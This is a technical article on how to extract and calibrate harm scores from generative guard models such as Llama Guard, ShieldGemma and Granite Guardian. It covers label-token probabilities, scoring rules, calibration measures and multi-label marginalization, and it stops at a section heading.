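# Extracting confidence scores from generative guard models

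## What a guard model outputs, and what a probability of harm would be

A guard model is a language model that judges whether a prompt or a response is harmful. Companies that run chatbots use one to check users' prompts, the chatbot's responses or both. The guard model writes a short verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", and the surrounding software passes or blocks the message. This verdict is enough for a yes-or-no filter, but an operator who wants to make the filter stricter, or to send only the doubtful cases to a human reviewer, needs a number to compare with a threshold. A generative guard model returns text, so the operator has to decide which number to extract and what that number means.

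### One moderation call

Meta's Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), for example, takes an input with four parts: a policy that lists numbered categories of unsafe content, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's, the conversation, and a description of the output format. Software wraps this input in a chat template, which adds the fixed text and special tokens used in the model's input format. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot advises stealing one from the zoo. The correct output is "safe" when the model is instructed to judge the user's messages. When it is instructed to judge the chatbot's, the correct output is "unsafe", followed on a new line by the code for criminal planning.

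A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. After reading the input it computes a logit for every token in that vocabulary, a raw number that is higher for a likelier continuation. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(token) = e^(its logit) / (sum of e^(logit) over the whole vocabulary)

Suppose that where the guard gives its verdict, "unsafe" has a logit of 4, "safe" has a logit of 2, and every other token has negligible probability. Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e² about 7.4, "unsafe" gets a probability of 54.6 / 62.0 = 0.88 and "safe" gets 0.12. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits. The sample code for Google's *shieldgemma-2b*, a guard that answers "Yes" or "No", prints a score of 0.731, which is the probability the higher-logit token always gets when the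 two logits differ by exactly one.

Greedy decoding outputs the most probable token, here "unsafe". With two labels, this is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5 on the probability, and *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) treats it that way. Sampling instead draws the token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same call would return "safe" in about 12 runs out of 100. Temperature is a number T that divides every logit before the softmax. Setting T = 2 halves the gap between the two logits and lowers the probability of "unsafe" from 0.88 to 0.73, while T = 0.5 doubles the gap and raises the probability to 0.98. "Unsafe" remains the more probable label in both cases.

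A guard model can give a score without generating a verdict. According to Google's *Model Page* for ShieldGemma, the models are generative but designed to run in a "scoring mode", where the output is the probability that the next token would be "Yes" or "No". Inan and colleagues likewise take Llama Guard's score from the probability of the first token.

### Four quantities called confidence

A field named "confidence" in a moderation log may hold any of four things, and only two of them convert into each other.

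If p is the probability that the content is harmful, the probability that the written verdict is right is p for "unsafe" and 1 − p for "safe". A confidence of 0.92 in the verdict therefore means a probability of harm of 0.08 if the verdict is "safe" and 0.92 if it is "unsafe". *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a benchmark that runs general-purpose models and dedicated guards on the same items, keeps these two numbers separate. The probability of harm is the probability of the "flag" option, and the confidence is the larger of the two option probabilities, so it can never fall below 0.5.

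If an operator mistakes confidence in the verdict for probability of harm and sorts a day's traffic by it, the plainest greetings and the plainest threats will both be at the top, with the borderline cases at the bottom. That order is right for choosing what a human should review but useless for choosing what to block. Converting confidence in the verdict to a probability of harm also assumes exactly two labels, so it doesn't work if there is a third, such as "borderline".

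A ranking score, unlike a probability, only has to be higher for content that is more likely to be harmful. The difference between two logits meets this requirement, as does p at any temperature. An operator can use labelled examples to set a threshold on a ranking score, but cannot read 0.8 as a four-in-five chance of harm. "Harm score" is the neutral term for any number from 0 to 1 that rises with the likelihood of harm, whether or not it is a correct probability.

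A severity score describes the content and carries no information about the model's certainty. Amazon Bedrock's content filters return a severity score in six steps from 0 to 1.0. AWS's *Score definitions* defines this score as the strength of the match between the content and the safety criteria, and explicitly not as the model's certainty. AWS uses the word "confidence" only for its detector of personal information. Google Cloud's filters return both a probability and a severity score for each category of harm, and the *Safety and content filters* documentation warns that either can be high while the other is low. In its sample output, a blocked response has a probability of 0.95 and a severity of 0.43 for dangerous content. For hate speech, the same response has a probability of 0.11, in the "negligible" band, and a severity of 0.28, in the "low" band.

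Neither the probability of a violation nor its severity can be calculated from the other. For example, an unmistakable playground insult might have a probability of 0.98 and a severity of 0.2, while an ambiguous question about growing a pathogen might have a probability of 0.15 and a severity of 0.9. The insult ranks higher by probability, but the pathogen question ranks higher by severity. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.196 for the insult and 0.135 for the question, which puts the insult narrowly ahead, but this calculation requires both scores and a severity scale on which 0.9 is four and a half times as bad as 0.2. Google Cloud lets its API customers block on probability alone or on both scores, whereas Google's *Safety settings* for the Gemini API describes blocking on probability only. It gives an example of the drawback: "The robot punched me" may well get a higher probability than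 "The robot slashed me up", though many readers would find the second sentence more severe.

### Harmful under which policy

A probability of harm must refer to an event that people can check, such as whether an annotator applying a given written policy labels the text as a violation. "This text is harmful" is too vague to check. For Llama Guard, Meta's in-house red team labelled 13,997 prompts and responses under a policy with six categories. The correct label for a conversation depends on the policy. For some training examples, Inan and colleagues removed every violated category from the policy and changed the correct answer from "unsafe" to "safe", leaving the conversation unchanged.

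A "probability of harm" has no definite meaning without a policy, so the quantity of interest is p(annotator labels it unsafe | content, policy). Whether the policy text changes a particular guard's score as it should has to be tested.

A benchmark's labels assume a policy on what counts as harmful, without stating it. The seven benchmarks that Hu combines include one where "flag" means an immoral action, one where it means a human toxicity rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 (Hu drops the items rated 3), and one where it means any of 14 categories of harm. When the policy is stated, people and models can apply it fairly consistently. Hu had two commercial language models relabel 150 items under the released policies, and their agreement with the mapped labels, corrected for chance, was 0.89 and 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But a guard with a narrower policy than the benchmark's will look worse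 than it is. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2% of the harmful items in Hu's comparison, and some of those misses were presumably correct under its own policy.

### Measuring a score

Ten invented cases show how the usual measures work. Annotators labelled four of them harmful, and two guards, A and B, gave each case a harm score.

| Case | Label | Score from A | Score from B |
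|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 2 | harmful | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 3 | harmful | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 4 | harmful | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 5 | harmless | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 6 | harmless | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 7 | harmless | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 8 | harmless | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| 9 | harmless | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| 10 | harmless | 0.84 | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.5, B flags cases 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, 3/5 = 0.60. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the guard flags, 3/4 = 0.75. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.90 / 1.35 = 0.67. All three values depend on the threshold.

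The area under the ROC curve covers every threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases flagged. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. B orders 21 of the 24 possible pairs correctly, so its area is 0.875. The area under the precision-recall curve measures how free the top of the ranking is of harmless cases. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at the rank of each harmful case. B's harmful cases are at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 6, so the average is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 4/6) / 4 ≈ 0.85.

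Recall at 1% false positives is the share of harmful cases caught when the threshold is high enough to flag at most 1% of harmless cases. With six harmless cases, none can be flagged, so B's threshold must be above 0.80 and recall drops to 2/4 = 0.50. The drop can be much larger in practice. Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason before its verdict. Across nine safety test sets, the model caught 76.9% of harmful cases at the default threshold, where its false-positive rate was 15.3%, but only 13.8% at 1% false positives.

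None of these measures except the ones tied to a fixed threshold cares about the size of the scores. Calibration does. A harm score is calibrated if, of the cases scored 0.8, about 80% are harmful. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the standard summary, and Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, define it on the confidence in the verdict. They sort the cases into equal-width bins by confidence and compute

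ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Five bins of width 0.2, each including its upper edge, are enough for B. Two cases have a confidence of 0.60 and both verdicts are wrong, so the gap is 0.60. Four cases have an average confidence of 0.75 and three of the verdicts are right, so the gap is zero. The last four average 0.925 and all the verdicts are right, so the gap is 0.075. Weighting the gaps by bin size gives an ECE of 0.12 + 0 + 0.03 = 0.15. Binning the harm score instead, and comparing it with the share of harmful cases, gives 0.19 from the same ten numbers, so two published ECE values are comparable only if they were computed with the same version of ECE and the same bins.

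The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the mean of (harm score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. B's squared error on case 5 is 0.80² = 0.64, and its mean over all ten cases is 0.16. Lower is better for both ECE and Brier.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at threshold 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Recall at threshold 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| F1 at threshold 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
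| Area under ROC curve | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Area under precision-recall curve | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| ECE, on verdict confidence | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Brier score | 0.48 | 0.16 |

Model A ranks the cases perfectly, because a threshold of 0.95 separates all the harmful ones from the harmless ones. But its scores are much too high as probabilities, averaging 0.92 when only 40% of the cases are harmful. A program that returned 0.40 for every input would have a better ECE (zero) and a better Brier score (0.24) than Model A, even though it could not rank the cases at all.

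Temperature alone would not correct A's scores, because a higher temperature moves them towards 0.5 but never across it. Subtracting 3 from the gap between A's two logits would put the four harmful cases above 0.5 and the six harmless ones below it, without changing their order.

In real guards, too, a low calibration error does not guarantee accurate verdicts. Hu fitted one temperature to each general-purpose model, which cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decision or the ordering by confidence. In the same benchmark, OLMo-2-7B had a lower ECE than Gemma-2-9B (0.127 against 0.168) but missed 54% of harmful items. When Hu excluded the least confident half of each model's verdicts, Gemma's error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, while OLMo's was still 24.7%. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard, a dedicated guard, has a high area under the precision-recall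 curve but also a high ECE and many wrong verdicts at over 90% confidence, though this comparison comes from the developers of a rival guard.

Liu and colleagues report the most quoted contrast, in which the guard WildGuard has an F1 of 92.8% on jailbreak prompts but an ECE of 34.9%. An F1 that high means at most about 13% of the verdicts are wrong, so overconfidence alone cannot explain so large an ECE. Either many correct verdicts had low confidence, or the two figures were not calculated from the same counts.

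Calibration also depends on how common harm is. Hu's benchmark is half harmful by design, which is sensible for comparing models but very unlike ordinary traffic. Suppose a score of 0.8 is correct on such a set, meaning the odds of harm are 4 to 1. If only one message in a hundred is harmful, and the harmful and harmless messages are otherwise of the same kinds as before, the odds become 4 to 99 and the correct probability is about 0.04. The ranking, recall and false-positive rate stay the same, but precision falls. B's threshold of 0.5 flags three quarters of harmful cases and a third of harmless ones, so only about 2 in every 100 messages it flagged would be harmful.

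## Reading the probability of the label token

The most direct harm score is the probability that the guard's next token is its unsafe label. The model already calculates this probability before it writes a verdict, so the score requires no extra computation. But developers calculate the score in at least four ways, and the results can differ enough on an unclear case to change a blocking decision.

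### From logits to a score

The standard procedure is short:

1. Fill the guard's chat template with the content and the policy, and stop at the position where the verdict is due.
2. Run the model once over this text and take the logits at the last position, which describe the token that would come next.
3. Pick out the logit of the unsafe label and the logit of the safe label.
4. Apply the softmax to those two numbers and ignore the rest of the vocabulary.

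Step 4 is renormalization. With z for a logit and p for a probability over the whole vocabulary, the formula is

score = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe)) = p_unsafe / (p_unsafe + p_safe)

The two versions are equal because the full softmax divides both exponentials by the same total, which cancels. Dividing top and bottom by e^(z_unsafe) leaves

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_unsafe − z_safe))

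which is the sigmoid function of the difference between the two logits. A difference of 0 gives 0.50, a difference of 1 gives the 0.731 of ShieldGemma's sample code, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. That code, in Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, takes the prompt "Create 20 paraphrases of I hate you", adds a policy against harassment, and reads the logits of "Yes" and "No" at the last position. It generates no text, although the prompt asks the model to explain itself step by step after the "Yes" or "No".

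Liu and colleagues apply the same renormalization to the nine guards in their calibration study, using each guard's own label words ("safe" and "unsafe", "harmful" and "unharmful", "yes" and "no"). The result is the conditional probability of the unsafe label, given that the model writes one of the allowed labels.

### The two constants in ShieldGemma's formula

Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, give a more general version, which in the notation used here is

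score = (p_yes^(1/T) + α) / (p_yes^(1/T) + p_no^(1/T) + 2α)

T is a temperature and acts as it does in ordinary decoding.

The smoothing constant α adds the same amount to both labels. With T = 1 and α = 0.1, a case with 0.90 on "Yes" and 0.10 on "No" scores 1.00 / 1.20 = 0.83 instead of 0.90. The effect is much larger when neither label is likely. A case with 0.03 on "Yes" and 0.001 on "No" scores 0.97 without smoothing and 0.13 / 0.231 = 0.56 with it, so smoothing reverses the order of these two cases. Smoothing also keeps scores away from 0 and 1. At α = 0.01, no score can exceed 1.01 / 1.02 = 0.99.

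The ShieldGemma paper describes T and α only as hyperparameters for temperature and uncertainty. Its reported results use T = 1 and α = 0, and the sample code has neither constant, so the published scoring rule is plain renormalization over two tokens. Anyone who wants smoothing has to add α to the probabilities, not to the exponentiated logits. A logit of 20 exponentiates to about 485 million, so adding an α of 0.1 would have almost no effect.

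ShieldGemma evaluates one policy at a time. For an overall score, Zeng and colleagues take the highest score across the types of harm. This maximum needs its own threshold. If a threshold flagged 2% of harmless messages under each of six policies, with no overlap, applying it to the maximum would flag 12%.

### Four rules applied to one case

Suppose that a guard should answer "Yes" for harmful content and "No" for harmless content, and that its next-token probabilities are as follows.

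| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.30 |
| "yes" | 0.05 |
| " Yes" (with a leading space) | 0.02 |
| "No" | 0.40 |
| "no" | 0.03 |
| all other tokens | 0.20 |

The three spellings of "yes" look like one word to a reader, but they are separate entries in the vocabulary. Greedy decoding writes "No".

Inan and colleagues note that "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token in Llama Guard's tokenizer. The simplest reading of their first-token rule is to use the raw probability of "unsafe" over the whole vocabulary, here 0.30. The model card is hardly more specific. In the forum thread *How to get the probability score from Llama-Guard*, ctdfuji quotes its instruction to turn the first token's probability into a probability of the "unsafe" class and asks for code to do this.

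**Two-token renormalization.** ShieldGemma's rule, which is also the one Liu and colleagues use, gives 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.40) = 0.43.

*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) fine-tunes Llama Guard 3 on prompts from Taiwan. To compute the area under the precision-recall curve, it derives a score from only the token that the model writes and that token's probability p. The score is p if the token is "unsafe" and 1 − p if it is "safe". In this example, the model writes "No", which corresponds to "safe", with a probability of 0.40, so the score is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60.

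*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy et al., 2024) computes the score for IBM's guard from the 20 most probable tokens. It strips the spaces from these tokens, converts them to lower case, and separately adds up the probabilities of those that contain "yes" and those that contain "no". It then applies a softmax to the logarithms of the two sums, which is the same as dividing each sum by their total. If none of the other tokens contains either word, the score is 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.43) = 0.46.

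The last column of the next table shows the same rules applied to a clearer case, in which the model assigns a probability of 0.030 to "Yes", 0.968 to "No" and 0.002 to everything else.

| Rule | Calculation | Unclear case | Clear case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | p of the unsafe label | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| ShieldGemma | p of the unsafe label / p of both labels | 0.43 | 0.030 |
| TWGuard | p if the verdict is unsafe, 1 − p if it is safe | 0.60 | 0.032 |
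| Granite Guardian | as ShieldGemma, with spelling variants added | 0.46 | 0.030 |

The choice of rule hardly matters in the clear case. In the unclear case, a threshold of 0.5 blocks the message under TWGuard's rule but passes it under the others, while a threshold of 0.35 passes it only under Llama Guard's rule. A threshold tuned with one rule is therefore not safe to reuse with another.

TWGuard's rule treats all probability outside the token "No" as evidence of harm, so it returns a score above 0.5 whenever the model answers "No" with a probability below 0.5. The score of 0.60 is the sum of 0.37 on the three spellings of "yes", 0.20 on unrelated tokens and 0.03 on lowercase "no".

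The rule also misorders cases near the boundary. If "Yes" has probability 0.36 and "No" has 0.34, the verdict is "Yes" and the score is 0.36. If the two probabilities are swapped, the verdict is "No" and the score is 0.64, so the score rises by 0.28 even though the model has moved slightly towards "harmless". Random sampling makes this worse, since the original example would score 0.30 on a run that drew "Yes" and 0.60 on a run that drew "No".

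TWGuard's rule is attractive because it needs only the log-probability of the token the model wrote. Its error can't exceed the probability the model gives to tokens other than the two labels, which is presumably tiny for a guard fine-tuned on those labels. Chu and colleagues report an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.970 for TWGuard on 665 held-out prompts, against 0.654 for the original Llama Guard 3. The scoring rule is unlikely to explain a gap that large, especially since F1, which depends only on the written verdicts, also rose from 0.676 to 0.965.

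Granite Guardian takes the label from the first generated token but computes the score from the summed probabilities of the "Yes" and "No" variants, so the two can disagree. Suppose the model puts 0.28 on "Yes", 0.14 on "yes", 0.32 on "No" and 0.02 on "no". The label is "No", but the score is 0.42 / 0.76 = 0.55. Padhi and colleagues compute precision, recall and F1 from the label, and the areas under the curves from the score. An operator who sets a threshold of 0.5 on the score may therefore get a slightly different F1 from the published one.

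### Probability outside the labels

Renormalization discards how likely the model was to write a label at all. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.0008 and "No" has 0.0002, the score is 0.80, although the model had a 99.9% chance of writing something else.

A large remainder, meaning probability on tokens other than the labels, usually comes from a setup fault such as a missing piece of the chat template, labels the guard never learned, or a reading taken at the wrong position. A general-purpose model may also be about to answer the user's question, refuse it, or open with a phrase such as "This message". Doubt about whether the content is harmful shows in the ratio between the label probabilities instead, so renormalizing is a better default than using the raw probability. Llama Guard's rule uses the raw probability of "unsafe", which mixes this doubt with the remainder. With 0.45 on "unsafe",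 0.35 on "safe" and 0.20 elsewhere, the guard would write "unsafe", yet the raw score is below a threshold of 0.5.

Inan and colleagues gave the moderation task to Llama 2 without fine-tuning, and it produced malformed text instead of "safe" or "unsafe". They recorded its area under the precision-recall curve on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real user prompts, as zero, against 0.626 for Llama Guard. The zero describes the written output but doesn't measure how well the model could rank prompts. The logits of "safe" and "unsafe" exist for every input, so the team could have renormalized them into a score, and even random scores give an area roughly equal to the share of harmful cases. It is unknown whether the model's scores would have ranked the prompts well.

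It is sensible to record both the renormalized score and the summed probability of the labels for every call. The renormalized score ranks the content, while a sudden fall in the summed probability is a reason to inspect the template before trusting the score.

### Errors that still return a plausible score

Most mistakes in this procedure don't cause a crash. They return a number between 0 and 1 that looks like any other.

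**Reading the wrong position.** A user-written *Tutorial* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, reports that the first token Llama Guard 3 generates is always whitespace. Code that reads the first generated token therefore gets the probability of whitespace, whatever the content. The tutorial appends the whitespace to the input so that the next token is the verdict, then reads the probability of "unsafe" whether or not the model would have generated it.

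IBM's sample code for Granite Guardian 3.3 uses lowercase "yes" and "no", where version 3.0 used "Yes" and "No". After an upgrade, a script that looks up only the capitalized tokens would keep running but would score two tokens that the new model rarely writes. Adding up the probabilities of the spelling variants protects against this.

**Matching substrings.** Taken literally, the matching rule in the Granite Guardian paper counts any token that contains "no", including "know", "now", "Note" and "another". It would also count "Eyes" as "yes". If 0.10 of the probability on other tokens in the example belonged to "Note", the sum for "no" would rise from 0.43 to 0.53 and the score would fall from 0.46 to 0.41. The same rule would fail on Llama Guard's labels because "unsafe" contains "safe". With 0.95 on "unsafe" and 0.05 on "safe", the sum for the safe label would be 1.00 and the score would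 be 0.95 / 1.95 = 0.49. Comparing whole tokens after removing spaces and converting to lowercase avoids the problem and still counts the variants of each label.

Some interfaces return no log-probabilities, and many return them only for the few most likely tokens, which may not include the label. In 2023, Inan and colleagues could not compute an area under the curve for GPT-4 because they had no probability score for it. A year later, Zeng and colleagues were able to compute one using the first token's log-probability from OpenAI's interface.

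When the list of token probabilities is short, the less likely label is often missing. Its probability is then unknown, but it can't exceed the smallest listed probability or 1 minus the sum of the listed probabilities. If "Yes" has 0.97, "No" is missing and the smallest listed probability is 0.002, the score is between 0.97 / 0.972 = 0.998 and 1. That is precise enough for a threshold of 0.5 but not for ranking the most suspicious cases.

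Code needs a substitute for the missing value. In FriendliAI's hosted copy of IBM's sample code for a Granite Guardian model that checks factual accuracy, both sums start at 10⁻⁵⁰. If only the "no" tokens are missing, the score is effectively 1. If both labels are missing, the score is exactly 0.5, which looks like an even split between the labels but means that the model was about to write something else. The function also loops over every generated position it receives, so the caller should pass only the position of the verdict.

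**Rounding.** ShieldGemma's sample code loads the model in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with fewer than three significant decimal digits. In this format, logits between 16 and 32 can only be multiples of 0.125. For logits in that range, scores near the middle of the scale are about 0.03 apart (0.500, 0.531, 0.562), so many cases will tie.

The loss of precision is worse near 1. If the softmax also runs in bfloat16, the score rounds to exactly 1 when the logit difference exceeds about 6.2. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens above about 17. Scores near 0 don't have this problem because floating-point numbers are much denser there. The ties therefore form among the cases the guard scores as most harmful. An operator who wants at most 1% false positives has to set the threshold near 1. If more than 1% of harmless cases score exactly 1, no threshold can separate them from the harmful cases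 that also score 1.

Storing the difference between the two logits solves most of this, provided the code computes the logits themselves in 32-bit arithmetic. The difference between the two log-probabilities is the same number, so an interface that returns only log-probabilities is enough to compute it.

### Why scores gather near 0 and 1

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct next token. For a guard with one-token labels, the loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. The loss is 0.127 when the correct label's logit is 2 higher than the other label's, and 0.007 when it is 5 higher. The loss never reaches zero, so each further pass over an example that the model already gets right widens the gap. Training on this loss also lowers the probability of every other token, which is why the four rules give nearly the same result on a well-trained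 guard.

This loss doesn't force overconfidence by itself. If the model could not tell 100 training cases apart, and annotators had labelled 70 of them unsafe, a score of 0.70 for each would minimize the loss on the group. But real texts differ, and a model with billions of parameters can learn each text's label. Moving the scores from 0.70 toward 1 for the unsafe texts and toward 0 for the rest then lowers the loss further.

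The labels make this more likely because they usually don't record disagreement among raters. Three people rated each of ShieldGemma's training examples, and the majority decided the label. A message that two of the three raters considered a violation therefore has the same target, "Yes", as one that all three considered a violation. Knowing how the raters split would have been useful for calibration.

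Liu and colleagues found the expected overconfidence in several guards. On the prompts of WildGuardMix, a benchmark with both ordinary and adversarial requests, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence between 90% and 100%. Nvidia's two Aegis guards and a guard called MD-Judge were not overconfident in the same way, though they are also fine-tuned language models. Repeated training can't fully explain the overconfidence either, since Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard for only about one pass over its data. The guards differ in base model, data and labels, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

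Temperature scaling reduced calibration error only slightly. Liu and colleagues fitted one temperature per guard on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied it to the other benchmarks. Llama Guard's average calibration error on prompts fell from 28.5% to 26.3%, WildGuard's fell from 14.4% to 14.0%, and Llama Guard 3's remained at 16.1%. A temperature fitted on data from the target benchmark worked better, so the gains may have been small partly because XSTest differs from the other benchmarks. Even a temperature that corrects a guard's overconfidence leaves its wrong labels unchanged.

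Developers use these scores despite their flaws, including to decide what people should label next. Padhi and colleagues ran early versions of Granite Guardian over unlabelled conversations and sent 1,000 examples with nearly balanced scores to annotators. Zeng and colleagues ranked candidate training examples by how far a model's probability was from 0.5 and mostly chose the closest. They also kept 10% of the examples far from 0.5, in case the model was confidently wrong.

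### Next-token probability and belief about harm

A more basic objection to the whole method is that a language model's probabilities are about which token comes next in a text. A probability of 0.9 that the next token is "unsafe" is a prediction about wording, and it doesn't guarantee that the output reflects any assessment of harm.

The score is the probability a guard model gives to a label token. When every fine-tuning example ends in a label from annotators, predicting the next token means predicting that label, and the loss rewards accurate probabilities. The score is therefore an estimate of how annotators would label the content, and interpreting it this way requires no claim about the model's beliefs. This estimate is what an operator wants, and the operator can check its accuracy against labelled data.

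The next-token probabilities of a general-purpose model can also carry enough information about harm to rank content. Zeng and colleagues computed GPT-4's scores from the log-probability of its first token after a moderation prompt. On their own test prompts, GPT-4's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.847, against 0.894 for the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma. On responses, the figures were 0.749 and 0.817. GPT-4 was not far behind even though the test favours ShieldGemma, whose training data came from the same source.

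The objection is stronger for unusual inputs, where the score can reflect the wording rather than the content. Liu and colleagues gave several guards two prompts that contain no request: a single space and the single word "unsafe". Llama Guard's harm score was 0.25 for the space and 0.82 for the word. Llama Guard 3's score rose from 0.10 to 0.47, while WildGuard's rose only from 0.01 to 0.08. One of the Aegis guards gave the space a score of 0.71.

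In another test, closer to normal use, they took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, replaced every response with a space, and asked the Llama Guard models to judge the response. A blank response can't violate a policy, so the scores should all have been low. Llama Guard 3's average harm score was 0.37 after the safe prompts and 0.84 after the unsafe ones, so it was largely scoring the prompt. An operator who filters responses can check for this fault by scoring harmless refusals to harmful requests. A guard with the fault will block many of them.

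## When the verdict takes more than one token

The label-token probability applies to a single position in the output. In Llama Guard, the first position gives the safe or unsafe verdict, and the categories come later. An operator who sends self-harm content to one team and weapons content to another needs a score for each category. If the guard outputs "unsafe" on one line and "S1, S3" on the next, the probability of "unsafe" carries no information about S3. In some other guards, even the main verdict comes after several other tokens.

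### Where the answers are

The guard model in *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) is trained to answer three questions in one output. It writes three lines in a fixed order, beginning "Harmful request:", "Response refusal:" and "Harmful response:", each followed by "yes" or "no". The model computes the third answer with the first two in its context. In the training examples printed in the paper, every refusal has "no" for a harmful response, so a guard trained on such data can probably predict the third answer from the second in many cases.

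If there is no response to judge, the last two lines should both contain "N/A", so a score renormalized over "yes" and "no" is meaningless on those lines.

Qwen3Guard has three levels instead of two. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) specifies that the first line must be "Safety: Safe", "Safety: Unsafe" or "Safety: Controversial", so the first token always belongs to the word "Safety". The second line lists categories, and when the guard judges a response, a third line states whether the response is a refusal.

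### Conditional, joint and marginal probability

A category label can have three different probabilities, which Praharaj and Kasundra (2025), in *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, define and compare. With X for the input, t₁, t₂ and so on for the output tokens, and c for a category label at position j, they are

conditional = p(t_j = c | X, t₁, …, t_(j−1))

joint = p(t₁ | X) × p(t₂ | X, t₁) × … × p(t_j = c | X, t₁, …, t_(j−1))

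marginal = sum of p(T | X) over all complete outputs T that contain c

A label's conditional probability is its probability given everything the model has already written. The joint probability is this value multiplied by the probability that the model writes that earlier text. The marginal probability is the chance that the label appears anywhere in a randomly sampled output, regardless of what else the output contains.

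Suppose a guard has only two categories, S1 and S3, and its first word is "unsafe" with probability 0.70. After "unsafe", it writes S1 first with probability 0.60 and S3 first with probability 0.40. If S1 comes first, it stops there with probability 0.55 and otherwise adds S3. If S3 comes first, it stops there with probability 0.90 and otherwise adds S1. There are five possible complete outputs.

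| Output | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| unsafe, S1 | 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.55 | 0.231 |
| unsafe, S1, S3 | 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.45 | 0.189 |
| unsafe, S3 | 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.90 | 0.252 |
| unsafe, S3, S1 | 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.10 | 0.028 |

Greedy decoding produces "unsafe, S1". The conditional probability of S1 is 0.60, and its joint probability is 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42. S3 isn't in the output, so logging only the written labels leaves it without a score. Yet its marginal probability is 0.189 + 0.252 + 0.028 = 0.469, higher than S1's 0.448. If the software routed messages by the written labels, a team that handles S3 would not see this one.

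If the guard had gone on to write S3 after S1, the conditional probability of S3 would instead have been too high. Most of the uncertainty is in whether the guard writes a comma or stops after S1. Once it writes the comma, S3 is the only category left, so its label gets a conditional probability near 1, even though the chance of adding it was only 0.45.

The most probable single output in the table is "safe", at 0.300, even though the guard gives "unsafe" 0.70, because four outputs share the probability of "unsafe". Comparing the probability of one complete unsafe output with that of "safe" is therefore biased toward "safe", and the bias grows with the number of categories. The highest category score is also a poor substitute for the overall harm score. Here it is 0.469, so a threshold of 0.5 would pass the message despite its 0.70 probability of "unsafe".

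The same sum applies to WildGuard's third line. Suppose the guard gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 on the first line, which labels the request as harmful or not, and gives "no" a probability of 1 on the second, which labels the response as a refusal or not. The probability of a harmful response is 0.80 after a "yes" on the first line and 0.10 after a "no". Reading the third line of the greedy output gives 0.80, while the marginal probability is 0.55 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.485. If the probability of "yes" on the first line falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the greedy reading drops from 0.80 to 0.10, but the marginal probability drops only to 0.415.

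### Searching the tree of outputs

Real guards have too many possible outputs to list, so Praharaj and Kasundra approximate the marginal probability with a depth-first search, which follows one output as far as it is allowed to go before trying the next. Their algorithm runs as follows:

1. Set the total for every label to zero, and start from an empty output with probability 1 and depth 0.
2. If the probability of the current path is below 10⁻⁷, abandon it.
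3. Otherwise run the model once and keep only the most probable next tokens, up to a cumulative probability such as 0.99. This is top-p pruning.
4. Append each kept token in turn and decode the result to text. If the text now ends with a label, add the path's probability to that label's total.
5. If the token is the end-of-sequence token and its probability is above 0.7, skip the remaining candidates at this point. A second rule stops when the end token is among the candidates "and this is the third token". The pseudocode doesn't make clear whether this means the third candidate or the third position.
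6. If the path has reached the depth limit or its end token, go no deeper. Otherwise return to step 2 with the longer output, its multiplied probability and a depth one higher.

Step 4 can credit a label before the output is complete because the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1. The probability of the prefix "unsafe, S1" therefore already includes the outputs that go on to add S3.

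Pruning can only lower a category's estimated probability. In the two-category example, the end token after S3 has a probability of 0.90, so step 5 skips the branch that adds S1, and the estimate for S1 falls from 0.448 to 0.42. Pruning at the first token does more damage. If the guard gives "safe" a probability of 0.995 and the cut-off is 0.99, the search never enters the "unsafe" branch and every category scores exactly zero. Liu and colleagues found several guards to be overconfident, so many of the cases a guard calls safe may be tied at zero.

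The text comparison in step 4 can overestimate the score. If the tokenizer splits "10" into two digits, the search would count S1 as a match partway through S10. And if the decoder drops the end token from the text, a path that ends in S1 is counted again when the end token arrives. Both errors are easy to test for on a handful of outputs.

### How much the search improves the ranking

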